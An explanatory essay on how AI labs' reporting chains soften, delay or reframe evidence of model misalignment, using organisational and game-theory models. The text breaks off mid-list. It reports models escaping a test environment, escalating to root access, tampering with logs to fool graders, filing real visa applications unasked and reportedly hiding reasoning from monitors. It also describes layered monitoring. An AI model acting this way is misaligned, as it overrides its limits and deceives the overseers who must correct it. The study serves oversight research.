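# How evidence of AI misalignment is softened, delayed or reframed before it reaches AI lab leaders

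## What counts as evidence of misalignment, and who has to hear of it

An AI model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. Companies that build large AI models look for misalignment during training and testing, but what they find is seldom conclusive. An engineer may see a model break a rule in one run out of fifty and not know whether the model or the test is the cause. The observation then passes through several people and pieces of software before it reaches anyone who can pause a training run or hold back a release. The report they receive may understate what the engineer saw, classify it as a different kind of problem, or arrive too late to matter.

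Misalignment evidence is any observation, conclusive or not, that raises the probability that a model is misaligned. A decision-maker is an executive, board or government with the authority to pause, restrict or release a model. The reporting chain is the people, groups and software that carry a finding from its first observer to a decision-maker. Filtering occurs when a finding is changed or lost along that chain, whether deliberately or not.

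Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, tests in which developers give a model a task under controlled conditions and record what it does. The record usually includes the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. Evaluators check this record for reward hacking, among other things. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as the designers intended. OpenAI gives an example in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, in which its models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During training, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It found a way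 into the environment that held the original, copied the answer and earned the reward, so training reinforced the copying.

Companies publish some of what they find in system cards, which are released with a model and describe its tests and risks. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on severe risks. It specifies which capabilities the company watches for, which safeguards each level of capability requires, and who decides.

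### Why the evidence is ambiguous

Another of OpenAI's training examples shows the difficulty. An agent had to publish a post with a specified "updated" time on a locally hosted social media site, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser ran with root privileges (unrestricted control of the machine). It used them to give itself the same privileges, changed the time and received a positive reward.

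An engineer could call this a broken task, since the interface lacked a function that the instructions presupposed, and fixing the interface would then resolve it. It could equally be a training fault. The model was rewarded after stepping out of bounds, so the behaviour should become more common until someone changes the reward, and OpenAI did find that such probing increased over one of the training runs behind the model. Or the model may have acquired an unwanted aim, a general readiness to use any access that helps it finish a job, which it would carry into settings where every tool works. All three explanations can be true at once, but they are routed differently. A repair ticket goes to an infrastructure team, while a suspected unwanted aim is a reason to stop and investigate.

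The same doubt applies to a case outside the laboratory. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The test was therefore faulty, but the model also went on to a real government system when no one had told it to.

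The details of a case sometimes favour one explanation over another. A broken task explains why a model looks for another route to the answer, but does not explain well why the model hides that route. In its review of the Hugging Face case, OpenAI found that models had tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs so that the automated grader would not notice the cheating, and this purpose was explicit in their chains of thought. Yet OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The transcripts do not show whether the behaviour is a narrow habit of beating graders or an early form of something broader.

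Good behaviour is ambiguous too, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can produce the same transcript as one that always behaves well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, includes a scale for loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Examples on its lowest tier include a model that can recognise an evaluation if prompted and may underperform when instructed to. The next tier covers models that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI describes most of this scale as exploratory. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays claims from unnamed Axios sources that some unreleased models already conceal their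 reasoning or write misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors. These claims are weak evidence until someone publishes the underlying cases.

### The reporting chain in late 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, lightweight classifiers first scan a model's internal activity for worrying patterns, though the most advanced training runs and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, skip this step. A second AI model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigative agent reconstructs the episode. Diario TI's *OpenAI* describes a further automated check for sensitive work, which compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert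 a person. In these cases, several AI systems select what the first human reader sees.

Staff can also raise concerns themselves. OpenAI's incident response plan sets out how to decide whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would add a misalignment protocol with escalation triggers graded by severity and clearer rules on who may pause an activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI pages staff at any hour and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These staff can therefore pause an experiment, but more senior people decide whether to release a model.

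OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, sits between the technical teams and the company's leadership. It can recommend approving a deployment, evaluating further or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above the company. It can also require measures to reduce risk, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring.

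These rules are changing. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. It added that the review's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, wording that leaves open which findings the group sees.

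It is also unclear who now assembles the evidence for that group. In the first version of the framework, from 2023, OpenAI gave the job to its Preparedness team, which was to send the group regular reports summarising the latest evidence. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget, in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), apologised for its own story and said the only change was the removal of Dylan Scandinaro as the team's head. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when TNW added OpenAI's denial to its article, *OpenAI split up the team that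 assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). TNW regards the division by subject as undisputed, and that division matters more for the flow of information than whether the team still exists in name. If nobody combines the reports, a pattern that runs across cybersecurity and self-improvement may go unreported.

A month earlier, OpenAI had placed its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports the argument that the merger gives safety staff an earlier say in decisions about models. Critics answer that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product.

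Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar arrangements in the frameworks they published in 2025. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff compiled test results into a report for the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided whether a model could go ahead. Staff could also report breaches of the policy to that officer anonymously. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 assigned internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, to review response plans. Both companies revise these documents often, so the roles may have changed since.

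Governments are last in the reporting chain, and what reaches them depends on how each defines an incident. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, but OpenAI did notify the European Union. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 a new White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put an official in charge of designing the process. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, includes notifying government. It defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by AI agents that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Much evidence of misalignment would not meet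 that definition, such as a suspicious line of reasoning with no accompanying action.

### Four ways for a warning to fail

When a company goes ahead with a model despite signs of trouble, one of four things has usually happened.

- An unseen sign: no person or program registered the behaviour as a cause for concern. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running in the evaluations where the Hugging Face intrusion began, as Diario TI notes. A security company's co-founder, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days.
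- A withheld finding: someone noticed the sign and did not pass it on, often because it fell below that person's reporting threshold, the strength of evidence below which a person does not pass a finding on.
- An altered finding: someone passed it on, but with its content changed or too late to be of use.
- An overruled finding: it reached the decision-maker intact, and the decision-maker went ahead anyway.

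Of the four cases, only withholding and alteration are filtering. The cases need different remedies. More monitors would not stop a chief executive who reads an accurate warning and releases the model anyway, and legal protection for employees who speak up does not help if no employee saw the evidence. All four look the same from outside the company, because the model goes forward in each case. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what the decision-maker had read and when.

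Automated monitoring blurs the line between missing a sign of misalignment and filtering it out. If a classifier scores a transcript containing such a sign as harmless, the sign has been missed. But if one AI reviewer flags the transcript and the next closes the case by mistake, the finding has been filtered out, even though no human took part.

### One finding in four wordings

Suppose that a tester gives an unreleased coding model the same repair task 200 times. The case is invented, and so are the figures.

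| Version and date | Wording |
|---|---|
| Observer, 2 March | In 11 of 200 runs the model edited the log of its own actions. In 4 of those its chain of thought gives the reason: a reviewer who saw the log would reject the work. The task itself was working. I put the chance that training has taught the model to hide things at 40%, and I would keep it away from real code until we know. |
| Team lead, 6 March | In about 5% of runs the model modified its log file, in a few cases possibly to avoid review. Too early to draw conclusions. We are repeating the test. |
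| Review group, 20 March | The test environment left the log file open to editing. Engineers have locked it, and the repeat test shows no further edits. |
| Chief executive, 24 March | Testing complete. One logging fault found and fixed. No open safety issues. |

The team lead's version is an example of softening, which means restating a finding as less severe or less certain than its observer judged it to be. It leaves out the 40% figure and the advice to keep the model away from real code, and it presents a motive that the model had written out as only a possibility.

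Delay means reporting a finding after the decision it bears on, or holding it until more data arrive. Here the review group heard nothing until the repeat test was complete. If the chief executive approved the model for use on the company's own code on 16 March, the finding reached the review group four days after that decision and the chief executive eight days after it.

Reframing moves a finding into another category, so that a different response seems right. By 20 March a question about the model's aims has become a fault in the test environment, which calls for a repair that the engineers have already made.

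Almost every sentence in the table is true. The log file was editable, and the edits did stop. But the lock prevented the model from editing its log, so the repeat test could not show whether the model would still do so if it could.

The team lead may have been right. Perhaps the observer missed an instruction elsewhere in the task that told the model to tidy its files. Filtering describes what happens to a finding and does not imply that anyone made a mistake. But the chief executive cannot tell from the version of 24 March whether the people below corrected an error or suppressed a warning.

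Some selection is unavoidable. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI used automated methods to search millions of records of model runs, and no executive can read even a small fraction of that. OpenAI also tunes its first classifiers to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms, so the later layers have to discard much of what they flag. To check what the classifiers miss, it sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity they pass as harmless, NDTV Profit reports.

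Weak findings are the hardest to select well, because several can matter together even when each seems too minor to report. Suppose a decision-maker thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has learned to hide its actions, and a certain kind of transcript is twice as likely to come from such a model as from a harmless one. One such transcript should raise the estimate to about 18%, which many people would not think worth an executive's time. Three, if independent, should raise it to about 47%. But if three testers each see one and decide it is too weak to report, the decision-maker's estimate stays at 10%. The rise would be smaller if the same faulty test had produced all three transcripts, but only someone who has all three can check that.

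## How much is lost when reports pass through several levels

James March and Herbert Simon's *Organizations* (1958) describes one way that reports lose information, called uncertainty absorption, in which people pass on conclusions without the evidence and doubts behind them. For example, a tester might read 200 transcripts, decide that an AI model is probably safe, and report only that verdict. The manager would have no transcripts to check it against and could only decide how far to trust the tester.

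Leaving out doubts matters most when someone combines several verdicts. Suppose eight teams each study a different risk. Each is 90% sure that its area holds no serious problem and writes "no serious problem found". A chief executive who reads the eight sentences as facts will conclude that the model is safe. But if the teams' errors are independent, the chance that all eight are right is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Every team reported its own view fairly, yet the chief executive cannot calculate this because none of the reports includes the 90%.

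### Losses that compound

Tullock's *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) and Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) are the usual sources for the argument that losses compound from one level to the next. If each person passes on a fraction *f* of what arrives, then *f*ⁿ of the original is left after *n* handovers. If each person passes on half, 1/64 of the original, or less than 2%, is left after six handovers. For half to be left, each person would have to pass on about 89%.

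Downs also applied the idea to orders passed down a hierarchy, and called the loss "authority leakage". An essay on Econlib calls the same loss in reports passed up "information leakage". It adds that the loss is hard to repair in a bureaucracy, because a manager who does not understand a report cannot ask the expert who wrote it directly and has to send the question back through the same formal structure.

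The 1/64 figure measures how much of the text survives, not how much of the warning survives. Six halvings reduce a 64-page report to one page. That page may hold everything the chief executive needs if every editor keeps the half most relevant to the decision, but it will hold the most reassuring 1/64 of the report if every editor drops the less welcome half. Tullock feared the second outcome. According to Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, he pointed out that an official's standing depends on pleasing superiors, so officials may have little reason to send the most accurate summary upward.

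### What review levels gain

A chain of reviewers also removes mistakes. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz studied how an organisation's structure combines the errors of the people in it. They developed the idea in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), where each person reduces what they know to a single yes or no, the most extreme form of uncertainty absorption. They wrote about firms choosing investment projects, but the same arithmetic applies to alarms about an AI model.

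Suppose each of *n* reviewers forwards an alarm with probability *p*. In a hierarchy, all of them must forward it in turn, so it arrives with probability *p*ⁿ. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, only one reviewer needs to forward it, so the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A committee falls between the two and forwards the alarm when a set number of members agree.

Suppose four independent reviewers each forward a true alarm with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2, and that 20 of every 1,000 alarms are true.

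| Approvals needed | True alarms that arrive | False alarms that arrive | Arrivals from 1,000 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four (hierarchy) | 41% | 0.16% | 8 true, 2 false |
| Three of four | 82% | 2.7% | 16 true, 27 false |
| Two of four | 97% | 18% | 19 true, 177 false |
| Any one (parallel routes) | 99.8% | 59% | 20 true, 579 false |

The hierarchy loses 12 of the 20 true alarms, but the chief executive receives only ten reports, and eight of them are true. With four parallel routes, almost no true alarms are lost, but the chief executive receives about 600 reports, of which one in thirty is true. If there is time to investigate only 50 of those, chosen at random, the investigations will find fewer than two true alarms on average, compared with the eight that the hierarchy delivers.

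A hierarchy also saves work. Each reviewer reads only what the level below has forwarded, so the fourth reads about 18 of the 1,000 alarms. The four do about 1,280 reviews in total, while a four-member committee that reads everything does 4,000. But the hierarchy is slower. If a review takes three days, a true alarm takes twelve days to pass through the hierarchy and three to pass through the committee. Sah and Stiglitz likewise found that losses from delay are highest in a hierarchy and lowest in a committee.

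The best rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a true alarm than to send up a false one. If we ignore the time and money spent on the reviews themselves, requiring all four approvals is best in this example only when a miss is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring three is best up to 49 times, and two up to 784 times. Beyond that, one approval should be enough. A company that fears a disaster from a misaligned model might consider a miss hundreds of times worse, but the ratio could be much lower if every false alarm halts an expensive training run. More screening is also justified when real problems are rarer. If only 10 alarms in 1,000 were true, each of these cut-offs would roughly double.

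### Weak signs and silence

In these calculations, each alarm is complete when it enters the chain, but evidence of misalignment often comes in pieces, like the three transcripts that three testers each thought too weak to report.

Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is misaligned, or odds of 1 to 49. Five testers, working independently, each see something twice as likely to come from a misaligned model as from a harmless one. Each observation doubles the odds, so the five together multiply them by 32. The odds are then 32 to 49, a probability of about 40%, which is high enough to stop most releases.

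But suppose each tester reports only observations that at least triple the odds. None of the five reports anything, and the chief executive's estimate stays at 2%. Nobody suppressed a 40% warning, because no single tester had enough evidence to give one. Any two testers could have met the threshold by comparing notes, since their observations together multiply the odds by four.

Abolishing the threshold might not solve the problem. Psychologists at Brown University found that people given weak evidence for a prediction sometimes consider it less likely than people given no evidence do (Medical Xpress, *No news is better news*, 2011). If executives react the same way, five weak reports that arrive one at a time could reassure them, and a single report combining all five would be safer.

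A decision-maker can also learn something from silence, but only if they know how the chain works. Suppose a misaligned model shows each tester a strong sign 10% of the time, a weak sign 40% of the time and nothing otherwise, while a harmless model shows a strong sign 1% of the time and a weak sign 20% of the time. A weak sign again doubles the odds that the model is misaligned, while a strong sign multiplies them by ten, which is enough to pass the threshold.

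All five testers will stay silent in 95% of cases if the model is harmless and in 59% of cases if it is misaligned. A chief executive who knows about the threshold should therefore lower the 2% estimate only to 1.25%. One who thinks silence means that all five testers saw nothing will lower it to 0.2%. If all five saw weak signs but didn't report them, the right estimate would be 40%. This is unusual because even a misaligned model produces five weak signs only about 1% of the time. The 1.25% estimate is the correct average over all the cases in which nobody reports.

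The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence that a model is aligned when each reviewer can report directly to the chief executive. Suppose that each of the four reviewers in the table raises the alarm with probability 0.8 if the model is misaligned and 0.2 if it is not. In a hierarchy, where an alarm reaches the chief executive only if all four raise it, hearing no alarm should lower the estimated probability of misalignment from 2% to 1.2%. If all four can report directly and none raises the alarm, the estimate should fall to less than 0.01%. An alarm is stronger evidence of misalignment when it comes through the hierarchy. It should raise the estimate to 84%, compared with only 3% when at least one of the four raises the alarm directly.

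### Vagueness without lying

So far, nobody in the chain has had an interest in the outcome. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a case in which the person with the information does. Suppose a manager knows how safe a model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chief executive initially considers every value equally likely. The chief executive decides how widely to deploy the model, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants the deployment level to match the model's safety. The manager wants a level 0.05 higher, perhaps because the team's standing depends on the launch. In the version used in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, each side's loss is the square of the difference between the chosen level and the level that side wants. The manager's report is "cheap talk", meaning that it carries no penalty in itself and the chief executive cannot check it.

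Exact reports are not credible under these conditions. If the chief executive believed every figure, a manager whose model's true figure was 0.40 would report 0.45. Once the chief executive learned to subtract 0.05, the manager would report 0.50. Sobel and Crawford showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, the manager in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the true figure.

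The size of the bias determines the intervals. A manager whose model lies on a boundary must have no preference between the messages on either side of it. With squared losses, this condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2. If there are three intervals and the lowest has length *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 0.2) + (*x* + 0.4) = 1, so *x* is 0.133 and the boundaries are at 0.133 and 0.467. Four intervals would require a negative *x*, so at most three messages are credible.

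The manager can report that a model is "poor", "fair" or "good". The chief executive responds by deploying at the midpoint of the interval for that message, which is 0.067, 0.30 or 0.733. A manager with a model at 0.40 wants a deployment level of 0.45. The manager truthfully says "fair", because 0.30 is much closer to 0.45 than 0.733 is. The manager cannot credibly add "near the top of fair", because a manager with a slightly worse model would say the same.

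In this account, a small difference in aims is enough to make reports vague, even if nobody makes a false statement. The most reassuring message is also the least precise. "Good" covers every model from 0.467 to 1, more than half of the scale, while "poor" covers only the lowest 13%. The phrase "no open safety issues" in an executive summary may be just as broad.

A bias of 0.01 would allow at most seven messages, and a bias of 0.1 at most two. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the manager's reports carry no information. Lecture notes from Columbia University state a theorem that equilibria also exist with every smaller number of messages, down to one. In the one-message case, the chief executive ignores the reports, so the manager has no reason to make them informative.

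Release decisions are often a plain yes or no. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) found in *Accept or Reject?* that when the adviser's bias is small and the decision-maker has no other information, the decision-maker follows the advice, so asking for it amounts to letting the adviser decide. Suppose that the chief executive would release any model with a safety level above 0.60, and the manager any model above 0.55. The models the manager recommends have an average safety of 0.775, so the chief executive does well to agree. But one model in twenty falls between 0.55 and 0.60, and the company releases it although a fully informed chief executive would have refused.

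The result changes when the chief executive can check the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of research, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. If a manager is known to have the transcripts and refuses to show them, the chief executive has reason to assume the worst, so managers with any good news prefer to show theirs. This pressure disappears if the chief executive does not know that the transcripts exist.

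### Adding more managers

Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) found in *Hierarchical cheap talk* that whether a second biased manager makes matters worse depends on how people behave. In pure equilibria, where everyone always responds to the same information in the same way, intermediaries cannot improve the flow of information and their order makes no difference. The *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) shows that increasing an intermediary's bias cannot make new outcomes possible.

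In the example above, a second manager with the same bias of 0.05 who hears "poor" would prefer a deployment level of about 0.117. Passing on "poor" leads to 0.067 and changing it to "fair" leads to 0.30, so the manager passes on "poor" because 0.067 is closer. A tenth manager with that bias would do the same, so ten managers would lose no more information than one. More is lost only if some manager's bias exceeds about 0.117. That manager would change "poor" to "fair", and because the chief executive would expect this, at most two messages would remain credible.

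When the bias is known, the damage depends on the most biased person in the chain, whereas the damage from careless summarising compounds with every level added, as in the 1/64 case. Shortening the reporting chain may therefore help a company little if the manager with the most at stake in a launch is still in it.

None of these results holds for mixed equilibria, in which people sometimes choose their messages at random. Intermediaries can then help, because an unreliable messenger can make exaggeration less worthwhile. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment that compared direct communication with communication through a mediator. People who communicated directly revealed more than theory predicts at first, but drifted towards sending the same message whatever they knew. People who communicated through a mediator moved towards sending different messages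 for different facts, and payoffs were moderately higher. Managers who are new to a chief executive may therefore be more candid than the theory implies, at least for a while.

### How far the assumptions hold

The least realistic assumption is that reviewers judge independently. Four reviewers who all read the same AI-written summary will tend to make the same mistakes. If their judgements always coincide, 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones get through, whether the reviewers sit in a hierarchy or on parallel routes. If their judgements coincide half the time and are otherwise independent, parallel routes miss one true alarm in ten, compared with one in 625 under full independence, while a hierarchy lets through 60% of true alarms, compared with 41%. Shared sources therefore make parallel routes less reliable but reduce the number of true alarms a hierarchy loses. They also weaken the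 five testers' evidence, and the estimate may rise only to about 4% if all five observations come from one faulty test.

Readers must also know about the bias to correct for it, and any bias they don't know about adds up with each level. Suppose that each of six managers adds 0.05 to the figure received from below, and that everyone takes the figures at face value. A model's figure of 0.40 then reaches the chief executive as 0.70. If the chief executive suspects only one manager of exaggerating and subtracts 0.05, the figure is still 0.25 too high.

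Reviewers' thresholds for forwarding a report can also change. In a chain of four reviewers, lowering the share of true alarms that each one forwards from 90% to 70% cuts the share that arrives from 66% to 24%. Softening makes the later levels stricter, because a weakly worded report looks less worth forwarding. If the first reviewer forwards 80% of true alarms and the next three forward 70%, 60% and 50% of those they receive, 17% arrive.

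Sah and Stiglitz accept that these probabilities generally depend on the organisation and on what reviewers expect of one another, but they identify a case in which reviewers do best to follow their own evidence whatever the others do. This holds if each reviewer's evidence is right at least half the time for both true and false alarms, and more than half the time for one of the two, as it is in the example. The result also requires every reviewer to want what is best for the organisation, and a person who carries bad news may have other reasons for holding it back.

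## Why people soften or hold back bad news

People hesitate to pass on bad news even when they have no stake in it. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested this in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). Each student in the experiment learned that another participant had a telephone message with either good or bad news. Students with good news tended to say so when they met the other participant. Those with bad news more often mentioned only that someone had called, and sent the participant to the experimenter for the details. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for "keeping mum about undesirable messages".

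The students had not caused the bad news and had no boss to please, yet they left out the part that mattered. They told no lies, but in a reporting chain this omission would count as softening.

In *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News* (1987), Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested why people hesitate to deliver bad news. Participants told another person the result of an intelligence test. They were slower to announce a failure than a success when the test taker could see them, but not when they were out of the test taker's sight. This suggests that messengers worry about how they look to the recipient. A written alert may therefore be delayed less than news given in conversation, although a single laboratory study is weak evidence for redesigning a company's procedures.

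People have some reason to worry about delivering bad news. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments in which people tended to dislike the messenger, even when the messenger plainly had no part in causing the news.

### Ambition, trust and project reports

William Read's *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962) examined 52 pairs of managers and their superiors in three large companies. He asked both people in each pair how serious the subordinate's problems at work were, and treated agreement as a sign that the subordinate had kept the superior informed. Agreement was lower when the subordinate was keen on promotion. The subordinate's trust in the superior weakened this link but did not remove it. Agreement is an indirect measure, since two people can see the same problem differently without either hiding anything.

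Charles O'Reilly used laboratory tasks and field data to study how people withhold information in *The Intentional Distortion of Information in Organizational Communication* (1978). People who distrusted the recipient suppressed more information, especially when it was unfavourable to them and was going to a superior. Some of what they suppressed was important to the recipient's decision.

Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed 56 software project managers for *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (2007). The managers' answers implied that they deliberately biased 60% of their status reports, making roughly 40% of all reports too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic. The managers also misjudged their own projects. In a model that accounted for these errors, only 10–15% of the biased reports were accurate, and only because a pessimistic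 bias happened to cancel a manager's error. The researchers found no significant difference in bias between high-risk and low-risk projects, so executives could not count on more candid reports about riskier projects.

Charalambos Iacovou, Ronald Thompson and Jeff Smith surveyed 561 project managers for *Selective Status Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2009). Optimistic reporting was associated with poorer project performance, but pessimistic reporting was not. Predictors of selective reporting included the manager's trust in the executive and the quality of their communication. A survey at one point in time cannot show that optimistic reporting damaged the projects, because managers of failing projects also have more to hide.

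In most of this research, the bad news is about the sender's own performance. The head of a team that trained a misaligned model is in a similar position to the software managers, because the news reflects on the team's work. An evaluator who found the problem is more like Rosen and Tesser's students, whose news was about someone else. A company that wants to find out where its reports are softened should therefore look first at the step where the people who discovered a problem report it to the people who may have caused it.

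### When a message grows more alarming

Bad news can also become more alarming as people pass it on. In *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains* (2015), Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier arranged participants in chains of ten. The first person in each chain read about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, then discussed it with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The messages became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different between chains.

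Participants passed along their judgements of the risk more reliably than the facts, because each person adjusted the message to fit what they already thought, which then influenced the next person. In computer simulations of this process, small biases became extreme even when the original message contradicted them. The direction of the distortion depends on who is in the chain. If the same is true of AI companies, a finding could become more frightening as it circulates among worried safety researchers, while the official version becomes milder as it passes through product managers. An executive who hears both might dismiss the first as gossip, although neither would reliably reflect the transcripts.

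### Fear, futility, loyalty and doubt

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Of these, 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Asked why, with more than one reason allowed, 30% mentioned the risk of a negative label, such as troublemaker, and 27.5% the risk of damaging a relationship. A quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing, 22.5% feared retaliation and 20% worried about harming someone else. The sample is too small to rank these reasons reliably, but it shows that people keep quiet for many reasons besides the fear of losing their jobs.

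People may believe that reporting a problem will change nothing, even in a company that punishes nobody for it. A tester whose last three warnings went unanswered in a ticketing system may decide not to spend an afternoon writing a fourth. The effect of loyalty is harder to predict. It can lead a researcher to soften or hold back bad news to protect colleagues before a launch, or to protect a company that seems more careful than its rivals. But Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that loyalty makes people more likely to stay and object when they might otherwise leave.

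A simple model shows how these motives affect the reporting threshold. Suppose an engineer sees a sign that indicates a real problem with probability *p*. If the problem is real, a report leads to a remedy worth *b* with probability *e*. Reporting also brings a penalty of size *c* with probability *q*. An engineer who weighs these things will report when *p* × *e* × *b* is greater than *q* × *c*, which means when *p* is above *qc*/(*eb*).

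Let the remedy be worth 100 and the penalty cost 20, both measured by how much the engineer cares about them.

| Chance of a penalty | Chance that a report leads to a remedy | Reporting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 3% |
| 20% | 30% | 13% |
| 20% | 10% | 40% |

In the first row, the engineer reports almost anything suspicious. In the last row, the engineer from the invented log-editing case, who put the chance of learned concealment at 40%, would be equally inclined to report or stay silent. An engineer who was nearly certain would still report. Fear and futility therefore suppress reports of weak signs first. Leaders may still hear about obvious failures and conclude that their staff are candid.

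Honest doubt lowers *p*, the estimated probability that the problem is real, but doesn't change the threshold for reporting it. Someone who suspects the test environment has a good reason to rerun the test before raising an alarm, and protection against retaliation will not change that. But someone who is afraid to report bad news can also use doubt as an excuse, by saying truthfully that the data are preliminary. Comparing how a team treats good and bad results can help distinguish doubt from fear. If the team asks for three replications of a worrying result but only one of a reassuring result, doubt about the method cannot fully explain the difference.

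### How far this applies to AI researchers

None of these studies sampled staff at AI companies, and researchers there differ from the students, industrial managers and software managers who took part. AI researchers earn a great deal and can usually find other work, so dismissal may harm them less. Companies also hire many of them to look for faults, and reporting a misaligned model is an achievement for these evaluators.

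Some of them have also criticised their employers openly. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a post by Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, who said he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. His colleague Mikita Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A manager in Read's three companies would be very unlikely to write anything comparable about an employer.

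Employees have something to lose by angering the company, because high pay often comes as shares. Few companies build the most advanced models, so a researcher who wants to work on them has few possible employers. Being hired to find faults doesn't stop evaluators from feeling that reporting them is pointless. It may even strengthen that feeling, because they see what happens to findings more often than anyone else does.

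People who can easily change jobs can also leave instead of arguing. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he posted that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Huo reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Resigning brought his views to a far larger audience, but someone who leaves can no longer pass on new test results. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their AI safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. If the most worried people tend to leave first, those still in the reporting chain will on average be less inclined to raise an alarm, even if nobody has pressured them.

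### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that the clause allowing it to do so should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. OpenAI then told former employees that it would release them from the promise.

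Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left that April. Transformer reported that he said he had given up his shares so that he could criticise the company in future. The agreements covered what people said after they left and did not forbid anyone to warn a manager. But an employee who can leave and speak publicly has some leverage over a manager who would rather not listen, and a promise of silence removes it.

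According to a *Washington Post* report cited by Transformer, employees also had no way to share relevant information confidentially with the outside inquiry that followed the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. That inquiry cleared the way for his return to the board.

The exit agreements led to *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024, which VentureBeat printed in full. Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI, and all four who were still there signed anonymously. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it concentrates on illegal acts, while the law did not yet cover many of the risks from AI. It asked companies for four commitments:

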